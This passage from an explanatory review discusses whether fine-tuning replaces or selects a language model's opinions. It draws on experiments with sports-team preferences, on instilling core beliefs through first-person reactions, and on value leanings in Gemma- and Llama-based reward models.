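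A more general problem is that the theory is flexible. It allows the Assistant to be different characters in different contexts, so a model that sounds liberal on most subjects and conservative on religion doesn't contradict it. After an experiment, someone can usually think of a character who would have behaved as the model did, so the most useful tests are predictions made in advance.

### Sports loyalties and everyday reactions

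Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on fewer than 100 examples each. Every example asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy was trained on answers that named teams from coastal states, and the other on answers that named teams from Southern states. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Both copies then rated nine political items from 0 to 9, including gay marriage, the two main US parties and the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

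The prediction failed. Both copies moved away from the original model on many questions, but mostly in the same way and with no overall lean to either side. Their answers favored both gun rights and abortion more than the original model's did. When asked to rate its support for gay marriage, the original model almost always answered 9, while both copies occasionally answered 1.

Some of this was probably noise. When Terry asked the copies to explain their unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. Terry also suggests that the training may have taught the copies to express opinions, which the original model tends to deny having. A shift toward a more opinionated character would fit the persona selection model, but that explanation came after the result.

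The experiment may also have been a poor test. Some states, such as Florida, are both coastal and Southern. No real fan has nearly 100 favourite teams, so the examples may have suggested someone who answers at random more than a loyal Southerner. With only one model and nine questions, the experiment can't rule out that better examples would have had the predicted effect.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their models more coherent evidence about one speaker. They started from a theory in cognitive behavioural therapy that a person's reactions come from a few core beliefs about themselves. For each of six beliefs, such as being incapable or lovable, they had GPT-4o write roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events like a late bus. They then trained copies of ten fine-tuned models, with 1.7 to 70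 billion parameters, each copy on the reactions for a single belief.

The test described 96 situations and offered six replies to each, one for each belief. The researchers focused on kinds of question not covered in training, such as how the speaker would cope or explain an event. On these questions, copies chose the reply for their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the average was 16.7%. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

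When the copies chose a reply with the right tone, it matched the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time. If training had only made them gloomier or more cheerful, they would have chosen replies for the three beliefs with that tone about equally often, or 33% each. The training also affected unrelated tasks. In five sets of models, copies trained to seem incapable were about three to six times as likely as copies trained to seem capable to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that both could answer.

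This supports the idea that a model infers a speaker from what the speaker says. But two results fit the persona selection model less well. The training changed the copies' judgments about other people by similar amounts, including a person who never appeared in the training data, so the belief did not stay attached to one character. Wu and colleagues also found that the copies had become more likely to choose the replies associated with their trained belief, whatever the situation. Correcting for this in Llama 3.1 8B reduced the shift to 6.1 points, and the shift was no longer specific to the trained belief.

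Every reaction in the experiment was written to express a belief about the self. An ordinary example answer about gardening contains much weaker evidence about its author's politics. Ordinary fine-tuning data also combines the work of many writers, and Wu and colleagues found that mixing in reactions expressing a second belief weakened the effect. A political version of the experiment would train models on liberals' and conservatives' reactions to everyday events, then poll the models about taxes and abortion.

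### How much of the base model remains

If fine-tuning replaces a model's opinions, two base models trained on different corpora should give similar answers after the same fine-tuning. If it instead selects among opinions the models already contain, some of the differences between their answers should remain.

Christian and colleagues made this comparison with reward models, which developers build from language models. They tested ten, each based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, with 54 variations on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "friends". On average, five of the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words were about relationships and none were about achievement. The Llama models averaged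 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

One developer trained a reward model on a Gemma base model and another on a Llama base model, using the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variations of "love" highest, and the Llama version "freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the base models themselves. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Raters' preferences therefore reach an assistant through a reward model that already has leanings from pretraining.

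How much of a base model's opinion survives fine-tuning seems to depend on how directly the fine-tuning data addresses the question. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on poll answers could replace almost any earlier preference on the questions it covered. The preference data that Christian and colleagues studied probably contained little about whether love is greater than freedom, so the base models' differences could persist. Most political questions probably fall between these two cases.

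Even a difference that survives fine-tuning may not reflect the corpus. Google and Meta have not released the training text for these models, so outsiders cannot check whether Llama's contained more praise of freedom or Gemma's more praise of love.
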